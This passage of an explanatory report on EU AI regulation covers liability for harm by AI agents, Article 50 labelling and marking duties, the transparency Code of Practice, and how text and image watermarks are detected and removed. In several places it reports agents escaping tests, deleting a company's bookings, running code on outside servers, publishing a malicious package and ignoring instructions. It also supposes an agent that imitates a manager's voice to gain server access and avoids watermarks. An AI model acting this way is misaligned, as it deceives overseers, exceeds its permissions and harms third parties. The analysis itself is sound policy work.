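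| That Halden's carelessness led to the agent's behaviour | It must prove this | A court could presume it if proof would be excessively difficult, and Halden could then try to disprove it |

Most of the useful evidence is on Halden's computers. The freight company can see that someone deleted its bookings but may not know who did it. Even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. To show carelessness, the freight company would need to know how Halden isolated the test, whether anyone was monitoring it and whether staff had ignored earlier warnings. Halden could also argue that its mistakes made no difference because the agent would have escaped even from a well-designed test.

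The withdrawn directive would have helped with that last argument but not much with the rest. Its disclosure orders applied to high-risk systems, and a general programming agent isn't one. If Halden had been testing a tool for screening job applicants, a court could have ordered Halden to produce its records and presumed carelessness if Halden refused. Parliament's researchers noticed this limit in 2024 and recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would therefore do little for victims of the kind of incident that prompted the MEPs' campaign.

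The freight company might do better in Italy, where the government has approved a draft decree with similar tools. Negri reports in *Justice* that a judge could order disclosure once the victim had presented a plausible case. If the defendant withheld documents that the AI Act requires, the judge would treat the victim's allegations as admitted. If the defendant had breached the AI Act, the decree would presume that the breach caused the damage. But Halden can breach the Act only if the Act applies to its test, so the dispute over Article 2 could decide whether the freight company benefits from that presumption.

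The freight company can still bring a claim, since national law applies whether or not Halden has released its agent. But it may be unable to prove that claim, even if it deserves to win.

### The October debate in Parliament

MEPs argued about liability in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, during a wider debate on global AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. She said that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted AI companies to be held to the same standard.

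Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus with McNamara, one of the four MEPs asking for new liability rules. Voss, who is also from the centre-right, proposed liability requirements in the same debate as part of an international inspection regime. This split within the centre-right makes the outcome harder to predict than it seems from the speeches.

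Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "big reluctance" in the Council, with no agreement in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. His account of the Council is probably fair, but he left out the opposition from Parliament's own internal market committee and the Commission's wish to simplify.

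Kokalari's case for waiting is reasonable for safety rules, since the AI Office has had its powers only since August. It is weaker on compensation, because the parts of the AI Act that haven't yet taken effect won't give the freight company a claim for damages either. Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger also has a weakness. People buy chargers, and from December the same kind of liability will extend to much of the AI software they buy, but an agent that escapes from a test is more like a factory explosion that damages the house next door.

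Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework since the July incident. According to Stanciuc, who cites Politico, it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Such a rule could apply before release, because it would depend on what a model can do, not on whether it has been put on the market.

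## What must be disclosed about AI-generated content, and why

The duty to assess loss of control applies only to the most capable models. Article 50 of the AI Act applies more widely, to ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots and image generators. Providers must build disclosure into these systems, and deployers must label some of the content they publish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty and give dozens of examples.

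The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties took effect. The guidelines would apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission has since added 22 translations to its page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), where it describes the guidelines as adopted.

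### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a genuine two-way exchange. Chatbots, telephone hotlines and lifelike robot pets qualify. A spam filter doesn't. Neither does a tool that suggests replies to a human customer-service worker, because the customer is still talking to a person.

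One prominent notice at the start of a conversation that the chatbot is an AI is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with an AI companion. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

Providers don't have to give this notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission borrows this standard from consumer law and applies it strictly, requiring "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers meets the standard. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't, because its users may include children and others who find it harder to recognise a machine.

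Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt, so the police can use an undercover chatbot. The exemption doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. Article 50 has similar law-enforcement exemptions for marking and labelling.

### Machine-readable marking

Providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Typical marks are digitally signed information attached to a file and invisible watermarks in the content. Providers must also make available a way to detect the mark.

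Two exceptions cover minor changes. One is for tools that help with standard editing, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye from a photo. The other is for systems that don't substantially alter the material they receive or its meaning. In the Commission's examples, an AI translation needs no mark, but an AI summary does. The Commission also treats turning a black-and-white photo into a colour one as a minor change, and altering someone's skin colour or body shape as a substantial one.

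Providers don't have to mark source code, single words, image captions or messages that machines exchange without any person seeing them. The Commission reasons that the marking duty exists to help people recognise AI-generated content, so it has no purpose where people aren't meant to read, watch or hear the output.

### Labelling deepfakes

Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered, in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. They can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark.

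The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. Under this reading, a realistic video of an invented woman testing a face cream is a deepfake, although she resembles no real person. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The Commission's reading suits the aim of preventing deception, but it goes beyond the usual meaning of the word, and a court might not accept it.

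Whether content must be disclosed depends on how it would appear to the people likely to come across it, including children and older people with little experience of AI, regardless of the deployer's intentions. Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

A website or broadcaster that only passes on other people's deepfakes is not a deployer and has no labelling duty under the AI Act. The Commission strongly encourages such companies to preserve existing marks and labels. The largest platforms may have to do more under the Digital Services Act.

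### Labelling text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety and the economy. The duty also applies outside journalism, for example to a weather service's storm warning on social media or a listed company's report to investors. It doesn't cover novels, private correspondence or a chatbot's answer to a single user.

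A text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception is large because established news organisations generally already have editors and a responsible publisher. The labelling duty will mostly affect websites that publish automatically and organisations without an editorial process.

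Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion-recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. This duty concerns AI that analyses people, not AI-generated content.

### Enforcement and fines

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. Anyone may complain about a suspected breach. The European Commission has set up an online tool for complaints about providers that the AI Office supervises.

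The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a design studio with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

### Five cases

The table applies the guidelines to five situations.

| Case | Must the provider mark the content? | Must people see or hear a notice? |
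|---|---|---|
| A tourist retouches a holiday photo | Probably not, if the changes are minor | No |
| An agency clones a politician's voice for an advertisement | Yes | Yes |
| An editor checks a news story drafted by AI | Yes | No, if the check was thorough and someone is responsible for publication |
| A comedy programme broadcasts a satirical deepfake | Yes | Yes, but it can be unobtrusive |
| An AI agent e-mails strangers | Yes, unless the message is very short | Yes |

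A tourist who uses AI to brighten a picture of a beach and remove a passer-by needn't label it, even when posting it on social media, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The tool's provider isn't exempt, but it must mark the removal of a person only if this changes the picture's meaning. If the tourist instead adds a husband who stayed at home, the provider must mark the photo. A hotel that uses AI to erase a building site from a brochure photo of the same beach is a deployer and should label the picture, since the change could mislead customers about what they are buying.

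The cloned voice is a deepfake because it resembles a real person and would sound authentic. The agency must label it even if the politician agreed to the recording. The Commission takes the same view of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, where consent seems likely. The client that ordered the advertisement isn't a deployer if it left all decisions about using AI to the agency. If the politician didn't agree, the agency may have broken laws on data protection, misleading advertising or people's rights over their own voices, even if it labelled the advertisement.

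The news story needs no label if the editor examined its substance, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar isn't enough, and a review by a second AI system doesn't count. The publisher must also publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the story. The exception covers only text, so the newspaper must label a realistic AI-generated photo beside the story.

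This exception will be hard to police. The Commission doesn't accept an editorial policy alone as proof of review, but signatories of the Content Code don't have to document their review of individual texts. An investigator who suspects that nobody checked a particular story may therefore find no record except the policy.

The comedy programme qualifies for the lighter duty if viewers can easily tell that it is satire, for example from its exaggeration or the channel on which it appears. If it shows a deepfake of a real minister shredding hospital budgets, it can disclose the deepfake beside the video or in the credits. If the scene looks like a genuine news report, the standard rules apply. They also apply to a programme that mixes satire with information, because the Commission gives priority to the informative part. A scene of the minister riding a dragon across the city probably doesn't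 need to be disclosed as a deepfake, because viewers wouldn't mistake it for real footage.

The provider of the e-mailing agent must design it to disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, perhaps with a notice at the top of each message. If the provider can't predict when the agent will contact people, it must instruct the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The duty doesn't apply if an employee properly reviews each e-mail and sends it personally, but having the opportunity to review it isn't enough.

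In a commentary on a draft of the guidelines, the legal publication Conventus Law points out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission chose not to add the concept through the omnibus reforms. It concludes that the guidelines go further than the Act. The demand that agents name the person they represent seems especially open to challenge, because Article 50 only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system.

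### What the Content Code asks of deployers

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections of rules for providers and deployers. An organisation can sign either section or both.

Deployers who sign agree to use a common EU icon or an equivalent label. The icon's main element is the abbreviation "AI" in capital letters, even in countries where people normally write "IA", unless national language law requires otherwise. Of the three versions, one adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and the third has only the abbreviation, so that deployers can add their own text or a link to more information. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icon significantly better when it included an explanatory word. Anyone may use the icon free of charge.

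Each person must be able to see the label without clicking on anything, no later than when they first encounter the content. The label should normally be part of the content itself, for example in the top right corner of an image. For text, it can go near the headline.

Video needs more than one label because people may start watching halfway through or see only a clip. In an hour-long deepfake with two advertising breaks, a signatory would show the icon at the beginning, after each break and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio starts with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language. A signatory may use a distinctive sound instead, but only if it teaches listeners what the sound means.

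The rules for artistic and satirical works are looser, and one of them fits the Act poorly. Bontcheva and colleagues mention end credits as a possible place for the notice, but Article 50 requires disclosure by the first exposure, and viewers see the credits only after the film. Signatories may also place the label beside a satirical video instead of in it, but the label will then be lost when someone copies the video to another website.

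Signatories must document how they apply the rules, tell their staff about them and correct missing or wrong labels when someone reports them with good reason. The scale of this work depends on the organisation's size. The label is meant to show that AI made or altered the content, not whether the content is trustworthy, so it means the same thing on an accurate storm warning as on a fabricated speech.

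### How the Code was written and who signed it

The Commission began the drafting process on 5 November 2025. It planned a first draft for December, a second for around March 2026 and a final version for May or June (Liebermann, 2025, *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice On Transparency*). The final Code appeared on 10 June, which left companies less than eight weeks to prepare.

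Six independent experts led the drafting in two working groups, one for each section. More than 180 stakeholders contributed, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*. This count is separate from the "more than 180" organisations on the first list of signatories, since contributing to the Code didn't commit anyone to signing it. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that, after the first draft, the experts recognised that no single marking technique currently meets all the Act's requirements, so providers generally have to use at least two.

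The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral signed only the section for providers. Meta had refused to sign the general-purpose code a year earlier.

The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The total somewhat overstates the breadth of participation because local offices count separately. The advertising network McCann and the media agency Universal Media each account for seven signatories. No national political party had signed, although parties are among the organisations most likely to publish political deepfakes.

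There is no official list of organisations that refused to sign. The November list didn't include xAI (the developer of Grok), the image-generation company Midjourney, or Amazon, although Amazon had signed the general-purpose code. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, since the Code is still open for signature.

The European Commission expects organisations that haven't signed the Code to compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain how they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities may reduce a signatory's fine because it carried out its commitments.

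### Whether labelling serves human control

Recitals 132 to 134 of the AI Act base the duties on AI-generated content on concerns about deception, impersonation, misinformation and trust in what people read and see. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) likewise gives the aim as reducing deception and manipulation. Problems of control appear separately, in recital 110, which deals with general-purpose models. Lawmakers therefore didn't base labelling on a fear of losing control. The case for labelling a politician's cloned voice, for example, would be just as strong if no AI could ever escape its developers.

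Labelling could still help people keep control of AI, whatever lawmakers intended. One argument is that it could help them detect manipulation. People control a model partly through the decisions they make about it, and a model could weaken that control by deceiving them. For example, an agent might send an engineer a voice message that imitates her manager and asks her to give the agent access to another server. If her company's software detected a mark showing that the recording was AI-generated, she would have a reason to check with the manager first.

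Such a mark wouldn't necessarily depend on the agent's cooperation, because a provider can add it automatically after the model produces the audio. But the protection is weakest in the most serious cases, because a model that had copied itself to an outside server might run there without the provider's marking software. The agent could also avoid the mark by using another company's voice generator that doesn't add one, or by asking for access in a message too short to carry a watermark.

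A second argument is that disclosure makes agents easier to trace. If an agent tells the people it contacts whom it represents, they know where to complain when it behaves strangely, and the person responsible may be able to stop it sooner. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The European Commission makes a limited connection between disclosure and loss of control. It wants AI agents to name the person they represent, partly so that someone is accountable for what the agents do, and it recommends reminders where users need "awareness and control over the actions of AI agents". It also says that marking built into a model may, where appropriate, be one of a provider's measures against systemic risk. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are both systemic risks, but marking is much more relevant to manipulation.

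However, even a perfect label on a video does not affect anyone's ability to direct, modify or shut down the model that made it. A model can also escape control without publishing anything that could be labelled.

The July incident is a good test of the argument about tracing. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files with one another and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Even if the marking duty had applied to those tests, OpenAI would have had little or nothing to mark, because the duty excludes source code, messages that only machines are meant to read, and an agent's reasoning and actions, such as web requests. The malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published in a public repository would not have needed marking either, because it was code.

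Marks are also limited as a way of tracing content, because they show that AI made something but not who asked for it. The Commission says that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A company's detector may show that its own system produced a recording, but that alone wouldn't identify the customer or agent responsible.

Visible labels are also limited because the deployer has to apply them. If an agent starts publishing deepfakes against the deployer's instructions, the deployer may not know there is anything to label.

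The requirement that agents identify themselves is the duty in Article 50 that most plausibly helps people keep control of AI. Through it, people can learn whom to contact while the agent is still active. But it works only if the agent follows the instruction to identify itself, and in July hundreds of agents ignored much clearer instructions. The reason for labelling deepfakes and news stories is to protect their audiences, which is enough to justify the labels whether or not they help with control.

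### Labels and documentation are different things

"Transparency" also refers to the documents that providers of general-purpose models must prepare, mostly for regulators and for companies that build products on the model. Content labels are for readers and viewers, and each covers a single text, picture or recording. When the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about transparency in August 2026, it asked about training data and copyright, not unlabelled deepfakes.

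Documentation is much more useful than content labels for controlling a model, because officials who learn from it about a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard can demand changes. Officials couldn't learn from labels, even correct ones, whether the provider could shut the model down.

### What Parliament asked for in November 2026

In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democratic processes by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times, members said that AI was increasingly shaping political communication and elections. They called for reform of European electoral law and for Parliament to assess the risks and opportunities systematically. The newspaper doesn't report any demand for a special label on political content. Article 50 already covers political deepfakes, but it treats them the same as deepfakes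 used in advertising.

Members also proposed adding new rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including one to protect a person's identity and likeness. This would fill a gap left by labelling. Listeners can learn from a label that a politician's voice is fake, but the politician still has no say in its use. People in that position now have to rely on data protection law and on rules about rights over images and voices.

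The other proposed right, to "algorithmic transparency", would give people clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. It would help someone whose benefit application was rejected using AI, even if the rejection letter contained no AI-generated text. The AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when AI makes or assists with decisions about them, but the rules for most such systems won't apply until December 2027.

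The same resolution says that AI should not replace human political responsibility and that its use in EU institutions should remain subject to human oversight. It also calls for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. None of these requests is binding. The new rights would be especially hard to achieve, because the Charter has the same legal status as the EU's treaties, and in practice every member state would have to agree to change it.

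## How marking works, and what labels do to readers and viewers

Unlike the company that made it, a newspaper or viewer who comes across a deepfake has to rely on evidence left by the generator to know that it came from a machine. That evidence can be attached to the file, embedded in the content or kept in the provider's own records. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories of the Content Code to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an optional extra. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough.

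### What each method stores

Metadata is information that accompanies a file without being part of the picture or sound. Most companies that sign it follow C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. When a generator finishes an image, its software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents. It then adds the hash to a note recording that AI made the image, and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. A checking tool recalculates the hash and tests the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the note. The note can also name the provider, the system and the model, but the Code does not require these details.

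An image watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but a suitable detector can find. Providers can add it while the model is generating the image or afterwards.

Fingerprinting and logging leave the content as it is. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a fingerprint is a short digital description of an item, which the provider can compare with other items later. It resembles a hash but stays recognisable after small changes to the picture, which would change an ordinary hash completely. Logging keeps a record of the output itself and suits text better. Both raise privacy problems, so a signatory that uses them must record only outputs and let users control what it keeps and for how long. Bontcheva and colleagues accept neither method as sufficient on its own.

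| Method | What is stored | Who can read it | Effect of ordinary handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A signed note in the file | Anyone with a C2PA tool | Screenshots lose it; format conversion, re-saving and uploading often do |
| Image, audio or video watermark | A faint pattern in the content | Anyone with access to the provider's detector | Should survive compression, cropping and screenshots, but heavy changes can weaken it |
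| Text watermark | A statistical pattern in the choice of words | Anyone with the secret key or access to the detector | Survives copying and pasting; editing weakens it, and a complete rewrite removes it |
| Fingerprint or log | A description or copy in the provider's records | The provider and anyone it allows to search | Nothing to strip from the file, but a heavily altered copy may no longer match |

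### The four tests and the detectors

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The Code explains the four terms as follows:

- **Effective:** people can obtain a detection result and understand it.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems.
- **Robust:** the marks survive ordinary processing, such as compression or paraphrasing, and deliberate attacks.
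- **Reliable:** the detector finds marks in unaltered content and rarely flags content that has none.

None of these tests has a numerical pass mark. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that the Act's recital on marking names possible techniques but no formats, protocols or measurement criteria. Bontcheva and colleagues partly filled that gap by listing the kinds of damage that providers must test for, including printing and scanning a picture. But there are no recognised benchmarks yet, so each provider may use its own, and two companies could both report 95% reliability after testing different things.

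Signatories must offer a free detector, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. The provider must delete submitted content as soon as the check is complete. Users can download a signed copy of the result, which would help a newspaper prove later what result it received.

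Providers must normally let the public use their detectors if the public may see the content. For plain text, however, they may restrict access to vetted experts until the technology becomes more reliable. Companies are using this exception. ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか？* (2026), a Japanese guide to text watermarks, reports that Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October for images, video and audio, but not for text. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata, but the text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations.

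Interoperability is most advanced for metadata, because C2PA already provides a common format. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a standard way of querying each other's detectors, add a public signpost that identifies the right detector, or build a shared detector. Until then, someone checking an unfamiliar picture may have to try several companies' detectors.

### How words can carry a watermark

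A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, roughly a word, from several candidates. After "The weather was cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" would do. Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine it. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern the key produces.

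Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google published in 2024. It uses the key to score the candidate words, then runs them through a small tournament in which higher scores win. Other methods divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words and make the favoured ones slightly more likely.

Suppose that the list changes at every step and always contains half of the possible words. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word passage should contain about 100. The typical variation around that number, the standard deviation, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. If a passage contains 130 favoured words, the detector calculates:

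z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

The passage is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would produce. An unmarked passage would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 times.

Editing weakens this evidence out of proportion to the number of words changed. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, analyse a method that combines the key with the preceding words. If it uses four preceding words, each signal depends on five words in a row, and changing any of them destroys it. When an editor replaces 10% of the words at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The surplus of 30 favoured words shrinks to about 18, and z falls to 2.5. The passage would have to be almost three times as long to restore the original strength.

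OpenAI tested its text watermark, textGrain, by replacing words with synonyms in 400-token passages. The table shows the results, as reported by New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) and ASCII.jp, alongside the calculation. The columns cover different watermarks and passage lengths, so only the direction of the decline is comparable.

| Words replaced | Expected favoured words out of 200 | z | Passages detected in OpenAI's test |
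|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 4.2 | 92% |
| 10% | 118 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 25% | 107 | 1.0 | 17% |

Detectors also catch a larger share of marked passages when the passages are longer. In another of OpenAI's tests, on passages about psychology, the detector found about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, got much lower figures for the public version of SynthID-Text. They generated answers to 500 questions with each of two models whose weights anyone can download, and set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400.

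These results don't show that OpenAI's watermark is better than Claude's, because OpenAI chose its own test material, and Nemecek and colleagues used a fairly simple detector and couldn't examine Claude's actual settings. But the results from Nemecek and colleagues raise doubts about the Code's 200-token threshold, above which plain text must be watermarked. Delbianco and colleagues also conclude from a simulation that edited text of about that length may be too short for a definite verdict.

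More optimistic claims describe what is possible in theory. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* says that as few as 20 words could be enough. In the example above, at least 19 of the 20 words would have to be favoured ones to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 10,000. A model can rarely favour words that strongly without writing oddly.

Text is hard to watermark when the model has little choice of words. After "The capital of France is", for example, there is only one sensible next word. Computer code has the same problem. Nemecek and colleagues also tested 364 programming problems and found that their detector did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

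When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users objected that it would damage the code Claude writes. Nemecek and colleagues found little evidence of this in the public version of the watermark. With the watermark, one model's share of working programs was 0.4 percentage points higher, which is within the range of chance, and the other's was 3.1 points lower. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than running the model again with a different random starting point. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, so poor detection of the watermark in code is less of a problem for providers' compliance than Nemecek and colleagues suggest.

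Delbianco and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that, in general, someone who can judge a text's quality and keep rewriting it can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. Watermarks can still be useful, since most people who copy a chatbot's answer don't go to this effort.

### Why a flag isn't proof

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half the time when it flags an article as AI-written, if few of the articles it checks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of those written by people. If an editor runs 10,000 articles through it and 100 of them are AI-written, it will flag 90 of those and 99 written by people.

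| | 10% of articles are AI-written | 1% of articles are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Articles written by people | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 900 / 990 ≈ 91% | 90 / 189 ≈ 48% |

The same detector does worse in the second column because there are many more human-written articles for it to flag by mistake. A 1% error rate is realistic, since New University reports that OpenAI designed its detector to flag about 1 in 100 unmarked passages.

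A provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more AI-written text. In the 200-word example, a threshold of 117 favoured words keeps false alarms below 1%, and the detector would catch about 98% of unedited AI-written passages. Raising the threshold to 127 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, but the detector would catch only about 70%. The higher threshold is better for accusations of cheating, because almost 99% of flags would be correct if 1% of the articles were AI-written.

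A correct flag can also mislead. The Commission doesn't require providers to mark translations, but Anthropic's watermark covers Claude's translations because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Anyone who reads the watermark as a sign that AI invented the content will sometimes be wrong. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that an unmarked text was written without AI, since it may come from another company's model or be Claude's output after an editor thoroughly rewrote it.

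Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that people accused on the basis of a watermark may be unable to test the detector themselves. Limiting detector access to experts prevents some careless accusations but makes the remaining ones harder to challenge. Delbianco and colleagues suggest that detectors should be able to return an "inconclusive" result, with separate limits on how often they wrongly attribute a text to AI and how often they wrongly clear one. Google's public version of SynthID-Text already has an "uncertain" result.

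Watermark detectors look for a key, whereas the commercial tools that many universities use look for typical features of AI writing and need no cooperation from the provider. New University cites a 2023 Stanford study in which such tools flagged more than half of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Because of this difference, the finding doesn't apply directly to watermark detectors, but Nemecek and colleagues note that watermark detection can still vary between languages.

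### Which generators leave marks

*AI Watermarking*, a June 2026 overview, says that marking by companies is limited but growing, and is most common for images. Text marking has since begun to catch up. Google has watermarked text in its Gemini apps since 2024. Anthropic now lists text watermarks for all its supported models worldwide, although the watermarks may be unreliable in some older models when developers change the settings that control how varied the wording is.

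OpenAI turns on its textGrain watermark automatically only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. For developers who build on its models, the watermark is off by default. If a company sells a writing assistant built on one of these models and Article 50 covers it, the company has to turn on the watermark or mark the text another way.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular image and video generators on 21 September 2026. They asked each for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street, or for both if it could make both, and got 17 files. Fifteen files contained some machine-readable sign that they were AI-generated. Nine of the ten generators added metadata, but only six added C2PA credentials that a public tool could verify.

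The researchers found invisible watermarks only from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. Other generators may also use them, because the researchers could check only for watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools recognise. The test was also done before the December deadline for older systems, so the missing marks don't prove that anyone broke the law. Still, most of these generators fell well short of the Code's two layers. Grok did better than some because its files carried verifiable credentials, even though its developer wasn't on the November list of signatories.

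Marking is harder to guarantee for models with publicly available weights. SynthID-Text adds its watermark as software selects each word from the model's candidates. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer also controls that software, so the provider can't make sure that the watermark stays on. Building watermarks into the models themselves, as Bontcheva and colleagues encourage developers to do, would help. For open-source releases, the documentation only has to tell users that it is good practice to leave metadata marks in place. The Code also relaxes its rule on protecting signing keys for models that run locally, because a key on a user's computer is difficult to keep secret.

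### What platforms do with the marks

Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four social networks and checked a day later which ones the platforms had labelled automatically. YouTube received only the eight videos. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The last column gives results from an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise. That test used different files, so comparing the two gives only a rough idea of any improvement.

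| Platform | Labelled in September 2026 | Labelled in Indicator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |

Every platform labelled Gemini's files, which carried both C2PA metadata and a watermark. OpenAI's files carried both too, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them. Adding more marks wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the files were already marked.

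When the researchers then downloaded their posts, most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect remained. TikTok consistently added a new signal showing that it had labelled the post, but the other platforms mostly didn't. If someone saves a labelled video from one of those platforms and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore have less information for identifying it as AI-generated than the first one did. Like the Commission, Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage platforms to preserve metadata.

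Performance on real posts was worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified on such risky subjects, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was small, and the researchers often disagreed about what counted as a deepfake before settling each case. The sample also included posts from before Article 50 applied, so the figure shows how much viewers could rely on labels in August 2026, not how well the new law was working.

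TikTok reports that it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). Without knowing how many AI-generated videos TikTok carries, nobody can tell whether it labels most of them or a small fraction.

### What labels do to people

Viewers have to notice a label before it can affect them. On Instagram and YouTube, some labels appear only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. X and TikTok show all their labels directly.

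Rijsbosch and colleagues also review experiments and surveys on people who do see labels. Several found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content and can help counter misinformation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that users generally value labels and would like platforms to label all AI-generated content. But other research has found that labels don't cancel out the harm such content does, can make people less likely to believe true claims, and can make unlabelled misleading content more believable.

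Work by Höltervennhoff and colleagues and a study by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan are among the evidence for both the benefits and the drawbacks of labels. The same label may show someone where a video came from and also mislead them about whether it is true. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't show whether labels do more good than harm.

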